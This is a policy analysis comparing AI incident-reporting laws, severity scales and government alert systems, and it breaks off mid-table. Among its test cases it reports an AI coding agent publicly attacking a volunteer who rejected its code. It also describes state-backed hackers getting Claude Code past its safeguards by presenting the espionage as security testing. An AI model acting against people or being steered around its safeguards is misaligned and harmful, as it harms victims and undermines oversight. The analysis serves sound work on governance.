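New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the time runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second starting point, a company could gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. In California, a developer whose engineers strongly suspected an incident on Monday could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when its lawyers finished their review two weeks later.

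According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's 15-day limit and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, but legislative leaders negotiated the shorter limit and the "reasonable belief" test. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and legislators introduced the agreed amendments on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

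The legislators gave up a broader definition of a reportable incident in return. The version they passed in June 2025 required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, a model acting on its own without a user's request, or the failure of important controls, if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't qualify. The current definition, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* reproduces, has California's four kinds of incident, so New York will receive reports of fewer events, though it will receive them sooner.

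Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It also uses the four kinds of incident and the 72-hour limit, and the 72 hours start only when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Illinois and New York both copy California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Illinois also has the same maximum penalties as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

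### No federal duty to report AI incidents

No federal law in force by mid-November 2026 appears to require developers to report AI incidents as such. The October practices on "SI control incidents" are voluntary, and the pending federal rule on cyber incidents would bind AI developers only if the final version covered them.

The state laws allow for a federal system. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's, and developers can choose to follow it instead. A developer that makes this choice and then breaks the federal standard also breaks California law. The state could in principle make a voluntary federal document binding in this way, though the October practices are probably not strict enough to qualify.

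A developer that chose the federal route would no longer have to send its reports to California. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it.

### Stolen weights under each law

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer finds that thieves have copied the weights of its best model. The model can help a biologist make a dangerous pathogen, and only the filters on the developer's servers have kept customers from using it that way. The thieves can run their copy without the filters, though nobody has been hurt yet.

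| Law | Must the developer report the theft? | By when? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Within 15 days of discovering that the theft has led to an injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has led to an injury |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has led to an injury |
| US federal law | No AI-specific duty | No deadline |
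| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because theft isn't a listed harm | No deadline |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for companies that follow the Code of Practice | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 March, after five days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for other companies | Doubtful, because the Act's definition requires harm | "Without undue delay", if the duty applies |

The 24-hour rule doesn't require the developer to report the theft, even if the police warn the developer that the thieves plan an attack that week. The rule only shortens the deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent danger, and the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until someone is injured.

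If the thieves' copy helps someone make a toxin that injures a laboratory worker on 20 April, and the developer learns of the connection that day, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services by 5 May, 65 days after it found the theft. The developer has a record of what customers ask a model on its servers, but not of what thieves do on their own computers, so it may never learn of the connection.

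It makes sense to limit the duty, because "unauthorised access" could include an employee who opens the wrong folder, and officials don't need to hear about that. But the states could exclude trivial cases better by applying the test they already use for deception, which developers must report only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would probably call the FBI anyway after a theft this serious, but the government would then be relying on the company's judgment for its warning, which a legal duty is supposed to prevent.

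### What officials must do with a report

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Must they review it? | Yes, with no deadline | Yes, with no deadline | Yes, with no deadline |
| Must they grade its severity? | No | No | No |
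| Must they pass it on? | No, but they may | No, but they must consider sending it to the attorney general | No, but they may |
| Must they publish anything? | Anonymised, combined information each year from 2027 | The same, from 2028, with any recommended changes to the law | The same as New York, from 2029 |

California and Illinois send reports to emergency management agencies, so if an official there recognises a dangerous incident, the staff who could respond work for the same agency. But California restricts reports about the internal use of models to staff with "a specific need to know", and a duty officer might not be among them.

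New York first planned to send reports to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Willkie (2025). They will now go to a new office within a financial regulator. The office can make rules and charges developers fees to cover its costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. It may therefore come to know the companies well, but it would have to bring in another agency to organise a response.

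The legislatures also described the purpose of reporting differently. California's legislature found that reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of that sentence but leaves out "assess" and "respond". These findings create no duties in either state, but New York's describes both laws more accurately.

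The rules on sharing reports could affect what happens after one is filed. In California and Illinois, officials deciding whether to forward a report must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Neither law directs them to consider the incident's severity. New York's office may consider the same risks, but the state's law also suggests considering the incident's severity, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate with other agencies. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a severity scale, though it does not define levels.

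The reporting provisions don't authorize the offices that receive reports to order a developer to shut down a model or hand over its logs. A governor might be able to order this under separate emergency powers, but no one is required to ask the governor to act, regardless of the number or type of reports.

### No public filings so far

No public record found so far shows that a developer filed a critical safety incident report in California in 2026, or that the attorney general sued a developer for failing to file one. The lack of known filings is weak evidence that none were made, because the state's public records law doesn't apply to the reports and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027. The lack of known lawsuits is stronger evidence that the attorney general didn't sue, because a lawsuit would normally be public, but the reason may be that nothing reportable happened. New York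 and Illinois had no reporting duties to enforce in 2026.

### Ortega's proposal for a federal regime

A federal law could connect reporting to action much more closely. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes one whose requirements would start before a model's release. The developer would first write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat to national security. For example, the developer might claim that the model can't help a programmer with no security training to attack a power station.

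An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to notify a federal agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. If necessary, the agency would coordinate efforts to contain it. Afterwards, the agency could investigate with access to the model and relevant documents, and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

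Ortega describes a case in which a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to power company staff. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would prevent such misuse, so it phones the agency six hours after finding the emails. The agency warns the power companies and tells the police what it knows about the attacker. Twenty days later, when the danger is over, the agency starts to investigate, identifies the trick that defeated the safeguards, and orders developers to test future models against similar tricks.

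The theft of the weights would probably be reportable under this regime by 2 March. The developer's case would have relied on its filters, which don't protect the stolen copy. If the case had shown that the model couldn't help with a pathogen even without filters, the theft would weaken the case much less. This seems a sensible way to distinguish the two thefts, and it doesn't require anyone to be hurt first.

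Ortega borrows heavily from nuclear power and aviation. American nuclear plants must report some events that are far from causing harm. In 2024, one operator reported that a backup barrier against radiation leaks had been out of action for eight hours, although the reactor was in no danger of melting down. Plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and the commission can change safety rules in response. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the commission stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. In aviation, one agency investigates accidents and another writes the rules. After a 2009 crash, the rule-making agency raised the minimum experience for airline co-pilots to 1,500 flight hours.

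The comparison is weaker for defining an incident. Nuclear rules list specific events, such as the activation of an emergency cooling system, which an operator can check against its instruments. "Weakens a claim" is much vaguer, and Ortega leaves open how strong the evidence must be. Users keep finding new ways around models' safeguards, and each could weaken a claim that the safeguards are robust. Developers might have to file reports constantly, and the agency could miss the important ones. Ortega acknowledges that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency check each case before release for a minimum set of broad claims.

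Secrecy is a harder problem because the agency would hold documents on what the most dangerous models can do and how their safeguards fail. Foreign spies would want to steal these documents, and publishing them would help attackers too. But much of the value of incident reports in aviation and nuclear power comes from letting other companies and outside experts read them. The agency could publish its findings after developers have fixed a fault, as software companies often do with security flaws, though some weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix.

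The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it might have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during internal testing, though Ortega notes that developers could write cases for internal use as well. Officials would still decide whether to respond. They would coordinate containment "if appropriate", and the proposal sets no severity level at which they must begin.

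## What severity scales have been built for AI incidents?

EU and state laws separate incidents that a company must report from those it need not, but don't rank the reportable ones. A Chinese standards committee sorts incidents at generative AI services into four levels. A research team has written an eight-step test, with five levels of severity, for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Both are recent and have little track record. Nuclear regulators have used a severity scale since 1990, and its problems suggest what could go wrong with one for AI.

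### Choices in designing a scale

A scale can grade the harm an event has done or the harm it could do. On the day it happened, a theft of model weights would rank at the bottom of the first kind of scale and possibly near the top of the second. Grading potential harm requires estimating a probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as an accident that has already killed ten people, but officials may reasonably treat the first as more urgent because they can still prevent it.

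Designers must also decide how to combine different kinds of harm. An AI incident can injure people, cost money and violate rights, often all at once. The usual options are to take the worst category or to add the categories up, and they can rank two events in opposite orders:

| | Injury | Economic loss | Violation of rights | Worst category | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
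| Event B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Which ranking is better depends on how far apart the levels are. On a linear scale, each level adds the same amount of harm, so event B is more than twice as bad as event A. On a logarithmic scale, each level multiplies the harm, usually by ten. Level 4 then stands for about 10,000 units and level 3 for about 1,000, so event A is worse, with about 10,000 units of harm to event B's 3,000. Adding level numbers on a logarithmic scale is therefore a mistake.

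Logarithmic steps suit events that vary enormously in size. If *N* is the number of deaths, a simple version is:

level = 1 + log₁₀ *N*, rounded down.

On the logarithmic scale, one death is level 1, 11 deaths are level 2, and a million deaths are level 7. A linear scale with a new level for every ten deaths would need 100,000 levels to cover the same range. But the logarithmic scale is coarse. If the faulty hospital update from the earlier example killed 11 people by Monday and 90 by Friday, it would stay at level 2 all week.

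These scales assume that people can measure injuries, lost money and violated rights in a common unit. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their own severity levels involve value judgments of this kind, and that scales with thresholds tend to favour harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage. They also point out that the same output can harm some people much more than others. A chatbot that agrees with a strange theory may amuse one user and worsen another's psychosis. Developers already try to identify children and users at risk, but existing severity scales don't adjust for who was affected.

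### The nuclear scale and its critics

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. It has seven levels, plus a level 0 for events with no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

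INES covers three kinds of effect: radiation that reaches people or the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, and failures of the safety systems that prevent accidents. An event gets the highest level it reaches on any of the three. Safety system failures count even when they cause no harm, but they alone can't take an event above level 3, however bad the resulting accident could have been. A fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant in 1989 knocked out several safety systems without releasing radiation and was rated level 3.

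Critics have several complaints about the scale.

- The top level has no upper limit. An accident reaches level 7 when it releases radioactive material equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million, and Japanese agencies' estimates for Fukushima in April 2011 ran from 370,000 to 630,000. Both accidents are level 7, although one release was about ten times the other.
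- Events with the same level can be very different. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is level 5 because it badly damaged a reactor core, though it exposed the public to very little radiation. The accident at Goiânia in Brazil in 1987, when scavengers opened an abandoned radiotherapy source, is also level 5, and it killed four people.
- Grades can lag behind events. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011, raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. To the public this looked like an accident that was still getting worse, when officials were largely catching up with releases that had already happened.
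- Each country rates its own events, so the officials who choose the level may also have to answer for the accident.

In 2011 the geophysicist David Smythe proposed replacing the levels with a continuous magnitude, *M* = log₁₀(20*R*), where *R* is the release to the atmosphere in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or its equivalent. Chernobyl would have a magnitude of about 8.0, and Fukushima, with a release of 500,000 terabecquerels, would have a magnitude of 7.0. This removes the ceiling and much of the room for judgment, but it measures only the release, so an accident without one, such as Vandellòs, would get no score.

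Logarithmic steps would be harder to define for an AI scale than for the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), because nuclear engineers can estimate a release in terabecquerels and AI has no equivalent unit. The number of people harmed is the nearest substitute, but it works better for deaths than for manipulation or lost control of a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency designed INES to explain events to the public, and tells countries not to use it to choose emergency actions.

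### China's four levels

China's AI scale comes from a guide to emergency response for generative AI services by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The committee published a draft in December 2024 and adopted the final version on 15 September 2025. The draft had four levels, "particularly severe, severe, moderate, and general", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024).

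MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the final guide grades incidents by the importance of the affected AI services and data and the seriousness of business losses. The draft also listed the extent of harm to society. Neither summary gives cut-offs between "moderate" and "severe" incidents.

The guide also sorts incidents into ten categories, such as data leaks and cyberattacks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces these categories to an existing standard for cyber incidents and notes that the guide also covers tampering with a model. The paper finds that Chinese AI rules in general deal mainly with harmful content and security, and much less with catastrophe.

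The level affects how quickly a company must report. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025) describes immediate reporting for "Level 3 and above" and routine reporting for the rest. Chinese emergency plans usually make level 1 the worst. If the guide does the same, companies must immediately report everything except "general" incidents. If level 4 is the worst, they must immediately report only incidents at the two most severe levels.

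The four levels are standard in Chinese emergency planning. The industry ministry uses them in its emergency plan for data security incidents, for example. China's general guidelines for grading cybersecurity incidents, which are separate from the AI guide, show how precise the criteria can be. Usually, any one of the following is enough for the top level:

- critical information infrastructure stops completely for six hours, or loses its main functions for 24
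- the incident disrupts the work and lives of more than 30% of a province's population
- it affects water, power, fuel, heating or transport for more than 10 million people
- it leaks the personal information of more than 100 million people
- it causes direct economic losses of more than 100 million yuan, or about $14 million
- attackers alter an important website or platform, and the illegal or harmful content that results gets more than a million views or 100,000 reposts.

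An analyst can check most of these criteria on the first day, without predicting anything. They combine a worst-category rule with numerical thresholds, and a catch-all covers other especially serious threats to national security or public order that the thresholds miss. The thresholds also reflect political priorities, since a million views of banned content can receive the same grade as a power cut affecting ten million people.

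The top level is well short of a catastrophe, a word Zhang and colleagues reserve for events that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They say this threshold is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. A minister who hears that an incident is "particularly severe" needs to know which scale the speaker is using.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) grades how prepared an organisation is, rather than how much harm an incident causes. It sorts organisations into four groups, according to whether staff can observe what an AI system is doing and whether they can control it. Organisations that can do neither are in the most dangerous group. Both questions are useful to ask during an emergency.

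### An eight-step test for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 incident features used in existing rules for AI and for fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. An analyst applies the criteria in a series of steps, called "gates", and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

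| Gate | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the analyst? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of case, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? | If so, escalate, even if no harm is confirmed |
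| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? | If so, assess them together |
| 5a. Harm category | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | If so, grade it |
| 5b. Severity | Is the harm at level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)? | If so, it may qualify for escalation at gate 6 |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Does containing it require international coordination? | Escalate if severity is 4 or 5, otherwise alert |
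| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others? | A further reason to act internationally |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries? | If so, alert |

For an incident that gets past the first two gates, the published rule for escalation is:

escalate if gate 3 applies, or if severity ≥ 4 and gate 6 applies.

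In the hospital case, the incident passes gates 1 and 2 once someone suspects the model. Nothing at gate 3 applies, because the model is doing its assigned job, but badly. At gate 4, the analyst groups the delays at twelve hospitals because one faulty update caused them all. Several deaths might reach level 4. But if all 140 hospitals that use the model are in one country, containing the fault takes no international coordination, and the incident doesn't escalate. If hospitals abroad use the same model and haven't yet installed the update, gate 8 could produce an alert. A government would need a separate rule for declaring an emergency at home.

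At gate 7, the analyst asks whether people can stop the spread, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state. For example, a company might delete false articles from a model's training data in a month, while readers keep believing them for years. How the answer affects escalation is less clear. The published escalation rule doesn't mention this gate, yet Gomez and colleagues say irreversibility helped escalate two of their test cases.

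The team left out the attacker's intent because analysts can rarely determine it in the first hours and because it doesn't change whether countries need to coordinate. The World Health Organization likewise requires notification whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the gates on ten documented incidents. For each one, they asked whether the framework would have escalated it, at which gate, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

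| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok create sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severity, after grouping |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severity, after grouping |
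| An AI coding agent publicly attacks a volunteer who rejected its code | Alert | Signs of a wider risk, without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
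| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written propaganda | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A pro-Russian network plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. The Moltbook case also shows the value of a separate gate for near misses. Researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. The actual harm was only level 2 or 3, but it could have been 4 or 5 if criminals had got there first, and a scale of actual harm alone would have missed that potential.

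Some other results are hard to derive from the published rules. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category, even after grouping. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the framework has no way to add categories up. Both still escalated at the severity gate, apparently because the team judged the combined harm severe. That judgment may well be right, but another analyst who followed the rules strictly could have stopped at "alert".

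It is also unclear why the coding agent case led only to an alert. The team classed it as "loss of control", and loss of developer control is supposed to trigger immediate escalation. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or its underlying model, so perhaps nobody could show that a developer had lost control. If so, an agent that hides its origin would be treated less urgently than one whose developer comes forward.

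Ten incidents is also a small sample. Even if the incidents were chosen at random, a framework that gets one in four wrong would get all ten right about 6% of the time. These weren't chosen at random. The team picked cases to cover particular risks, and the two propaganda cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases. The list includes hardly any of the routine faults that would make up most of the reports a regulator receives, so it can't show how often the framework would raise false alarms.

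The same people designed the gates, chose the incidents and judged the results, with no independent raters. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently and recommend exercises with a wider group. For now, the test is useful mainly for finding weak points in the rules, which was its main purpose, and doesn't establish how accurate the framework is.

Gomez and Machado report in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them. A government that applies its severity scale only to incidents that companies report would never have graded these campaigns, even with better gates.

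### Should a trigger wait for confirmed harm?

Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 because most of the triggers in these laws require harm to have already happened. Gomez and Machado warn that it may be too late to intervene by the time harm is confirmed.

For stolen weights, the team quotes SB 53's whistleblower definition. The law's definition for reporting is narrower, so the criticism is stronger than the team suggests.

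A regulator could reply that a legal duty with penalties should depend on events that a court can verify, and that injuries leave evidence. The regulator could add that the EU's Code of Practice already covers stolen weights, and that early triggers could produce too many reports. Mitiga's co-founder counted roughly 30 episodes of unauthorised behaviour between July and October 2026. If each had qualified as a loss of control, governments would have faced about two international escalations a week.

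The reply about evidence is weak for stolen weights, because investigators can verify a theft. It is stronger for help with weapons, because chatbots answer many chemistry questions and someone has to decide which answers amount to assistance with a nerve agent. The worry about too many reports applies mostly to loss of control, where small failures are common. Legislators could therefore add stolen weights to the list of reportable incidents now, and define the other two triggers more narrowly before making them automatic.

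### Can anyone apply the thresholds in a hurry?

The other criticism is that the AI Act's wording is hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues argue that to use its fundamental rights category as a trigger, someone would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one and find signs of infringement in the developer's data. An engineer can't do that during an emergency. They also object to "serious harm to a person's health" because developers have no measurable threshold for "serious".

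They are also unhappy with SB 53's precise numbers. A cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall far short of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. They prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which uses several moderate thresholds, including:

- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected
- more than 24 hours of disruption
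- at least two EU countries affected
- more than €100,000 in losses.

A regulator could reply that broad words are meant to cover harms nobody predicted, and that companies apply standards such as "reasonable" and "serious" every day with legal advice. The law also gives companies days to decide in most cases, and the Commission's draft guidance has made the health threshold easier to apply by counting hospital stays.

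These replies work for an ordinary report, which a lawyer can write in a week, but not for a decision to activate an emergency plan that night. For that, Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance and testing them in exercises. These will sometimes give odd results. With a 10% threshold, delays at twelve of 140 hospitals would fall just short, at 8.6%, though they would count if they lasted more than a day. It is safer to require action when a threshold is met but still let officials act when it isn't, so that they can respond to the twelve hospitals if they are worried.

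### Grading the Claude Code espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were backed by a Chinese state agency had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers tricked the model into doing most of the work by presenting the task as legitimate security testing, and they got into a small number of the organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign, closed the accounts and told victims and the authorities.

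No official grade for the campaign appears to be public. The first two grades below come from applying each scale's wording to these facts, and the researchers assigned the third themselves.

| Scale | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber severity schema | Level 3 of 5, orange | If American agencies or major companies were among the victims, demonstrable harm to national security or foreign relations was likely |
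| OECD classes | AI incident, probably not a serious one | The hackers broke into private systems and took data, but nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed |
| Gomez and colleagues | Escalate, the highest result | A state-backed campaign crossed several borders |

The grades differ mostly because the scales have different purposes. The OECD's classes record what kind of harm occurred, and by that standard the campaign was unremarkable. The American schema grades the danger to the United States. If all the victims had been in Europe, the American level might have fallen to yellow or green, but the OECD's class and the researchers' result would have stayed the same.

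As in the dam example, CISA's score would probably rise once officials knew that a foreign state was responsible, but the researchers' result shouldn't depend on whether the hackers worked for a government or a criminal gang.

However, Gomez and colleagues report that the campaign reached "escalate" through gate 3, immediate escalation. This is surprising because the hackers didn't steal Claude's weights or ask for help with a weapon of mass destruction. The only remaining trigger is loss of developer control. If Anthropic lost control because outsiders got Claude to break the company's rules, then every successful attempt to get around a model's safeguards is an international emergency. The American agencies' definition of an SI control incident would exclude the campaign, because people instructed the model. It might have been simpler to escalate the campaign on severity and cross-border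 spread, though an analyst would then have had to argue that a few break-ins amounted to level 4.

### Would two analysts give the same grade?

No published study found so far measures whether independent raters agree on the severity of AI incidents. The disagreements in the espionage case suggest that raters would often disagree, at least without training.

A test would be cheap. Researchers could give the same 100 incident reports to two analysts who can't consult each other and compare the grades. Simple agreement would be misleading, because most reports are minor and two careless analysts would agree on those by luck. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

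κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of reports on which the analysts agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose that each analyst escalates 10 of the 100 reports and that they agree on 90 reports overall. They would agree on 82 by chance, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Of the 15 reports that at least one analyst escalates, both escalate only 5. Whether a government heard about the other 10 would depend on which analyst was on duty.

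Worked examples can help. The INES manual explains the ratings of many real and invented events. The ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues assessed could start a similar collection for AI, particularly those whose results were hard to justify.

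## What should each alert level oblige a government to do?

An alert level can require named officials to take certain steps when it rises, as well as describe how severe an incident is. Without such requirements, two analysts may agree that an incident is level 4 and still not know who should do what about it. INES, the nuclear scale, only describes events, while the British cyber categories also determine who leads the response. When officials changed the level of the colour-coded terrorism alert that the United States used from 2002 to 2011, it was unclear what the change required.

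### Nine years of colours

*Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (Bush, 2002) set out five levels of risk: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The system bound federal agencies but was voluntary for states, cities and companies.

A new colour did formally require action, because the directive told each agency to prepare protective measures for every level. But agencies wrote their own lists, and the directive only suggested steps they "should consider". At orange, these included taking extra precautions at public events and possibly moving or cancelling them. The directive also didn't explain what evidence separated a "significant" risk (yellow) from a "high" one (orange). *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) points out that an earlier federal plan, from January 2001, had described the intelligence that would trigger each of its levels.

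The country started at yellow, and officials raised the level eight times.

| Raised | New level | Where it applied | Lowered | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | Orange | Whole country | 24 September 2002 | 14 |
| 7 February 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 27 February 2003 | 20 |
| 17 March 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 16 April 2003 | 30 |
| 20 May 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 30 May 2003 | 10 |
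| 21 December 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 9 January 2004 | 19 |
| 1 August 2004 | Orange | Financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | 10 November 2004 | 101 |
| 7 July 2005 | Orange | Public transport | 12 August 2005 | 36 |
| 10 August 2006 | Red for flights from Britain, orange for other flights | Aviation | Red became orange after three days, and orange stayed until 2011 | About 1,700 |

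The five national alerts lasted 19 days on average. The later alerts were better targeted but lasted longer, and the last one ended only when the government abolished the system. Officials never lowered the national level to blue or green.

According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, federal agencies and states generally received no specific guidance on what to do when the level rose to orange. The Transparency Policy Project reports that 16 of the 24 federal agencies in a GAO survey had heard about changes in the level from the media before homeland security officials told them. Agencies also said orange made little difference to their work because their security was always tight.

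Cities and states gradually stopped reacting to alerts. Phoenix put its police on 12-hour shifts for the first orange alert but did nothing comparable for later ones. In polls from 2003 that Shapiro and Cohen cite, 73% of respondents could name the current level and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine.

People expected public buildings to close under a red alert, but not under the lower levels. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the administration lowered the level to yellow so that it could return to orange when the war began. An unnamed official told reporters that the aim was to avoid having to go to red. The lower levels were easy to ignore because their duties were vague, and officials adjusted them to avoid the one drastic duty that came with red.

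### The review and the replacement

The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force, which reviewed the colour-coded alerts in 2009, was less critical than the auditors had been. It judged that the system worked reasonably well for agencies, police forces and companies, many of which had written detailed plans by then, but poorly for the public. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since GAO later credited the department with issuing more specific warnings from August 2004 onward.

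The task force split evenly on whether to keep colours. If they were kept, the task force recommended three levels instead of five, and an automatic return to the lowest level within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified a longer alert. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records co-chair William Webster as saying that the burden should fall on those who want to keep an alert in place.

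Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, scrapped the colour-coded terrorism alerts in April 2011. She said they had "faded in utility" (The Washington Times, 2011). The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, has two kinds of alert. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat without a known time or place, and an "imminent" alert warns of one expected very soon. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *NTAS Process* (2011), every alert has an end date.

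Under the new system, the department issues an alert only when it knows enough to reasonably recommend protective measures, according to AMWA, an association of American water utilities. This avoids vague warnings, but the threshold was so high that the department issued no alerts from the system's launch until at least May 2015, as Grossman (2015) found in a Stanford thesis. In December 2015 the department added "bulletins" for general trends. A June 2025 bulletin about the conflict with Iran had its expiry date, 22 September, on the first page.

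Issuing no alert can also raise doubts. HSToday's opinion article *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) criticized the department for having issued no alert by the second day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The department may have had no specific threat to report, but the public couldn't tell whether that was the reason or the department was slow to act.

### When the level assigns the work

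In France and Spain, each public alert level refers to a response plan. In the French system that Shapiro and Cohen describe, the prime minister's office chose the level, and each level required specific measures, such as replacing metal rubbish bins with plastic bags or adding checks at government buildings. At Spain's highest level, officials screened more passengers on public transport. The US federal government lacks the legal authority to order most such measures from states and companies, so Shapiro and Cohen proposed that it negotiate with them in advance a set of measures for each level.

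China uses levels to decide which government leads the response. Under its 2014 plan for environmental emergencies, a county government leads at level IV, the mildest, a city government at level III, and a provincial government at levels II and I. Under the national emergency law, if an event crosses a boundary, the government above both areas takes responsibility, and a county that can't cope must ask the government above it to take over. A county official facing a chemical spill therefore knows whether to take command or hand over before anyone has decided how to clean it up.

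It isn't clear how this would work for AI. TC260's guide for generative AI has four severity levels, and Zhang and colleagues report that it follows the law's four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. But the guide mainly covers what companies should do. The geographical rule also fits AI badly. If two hospitals in different provinces had trouble with the same model, the lowest government with authority over both would be the central one, so it could become responsible for even a minor software fault.

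These precedents are stronger evidence against vague alert levels than for levels with fixed duties. Shapiro and Cohen describe how the French and Spanish plans work but don't measure whether the plans prevented attacks or saved lives. The American system had other faults, including public suspicion about the timing of its alerts, so clearer duties alone might not have made it work.

### Triggers and actions proposed for AI

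The main published ideas differ in how much they would require of a government.

| Proposal | Trigger | Action | Who acts | Legal power it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
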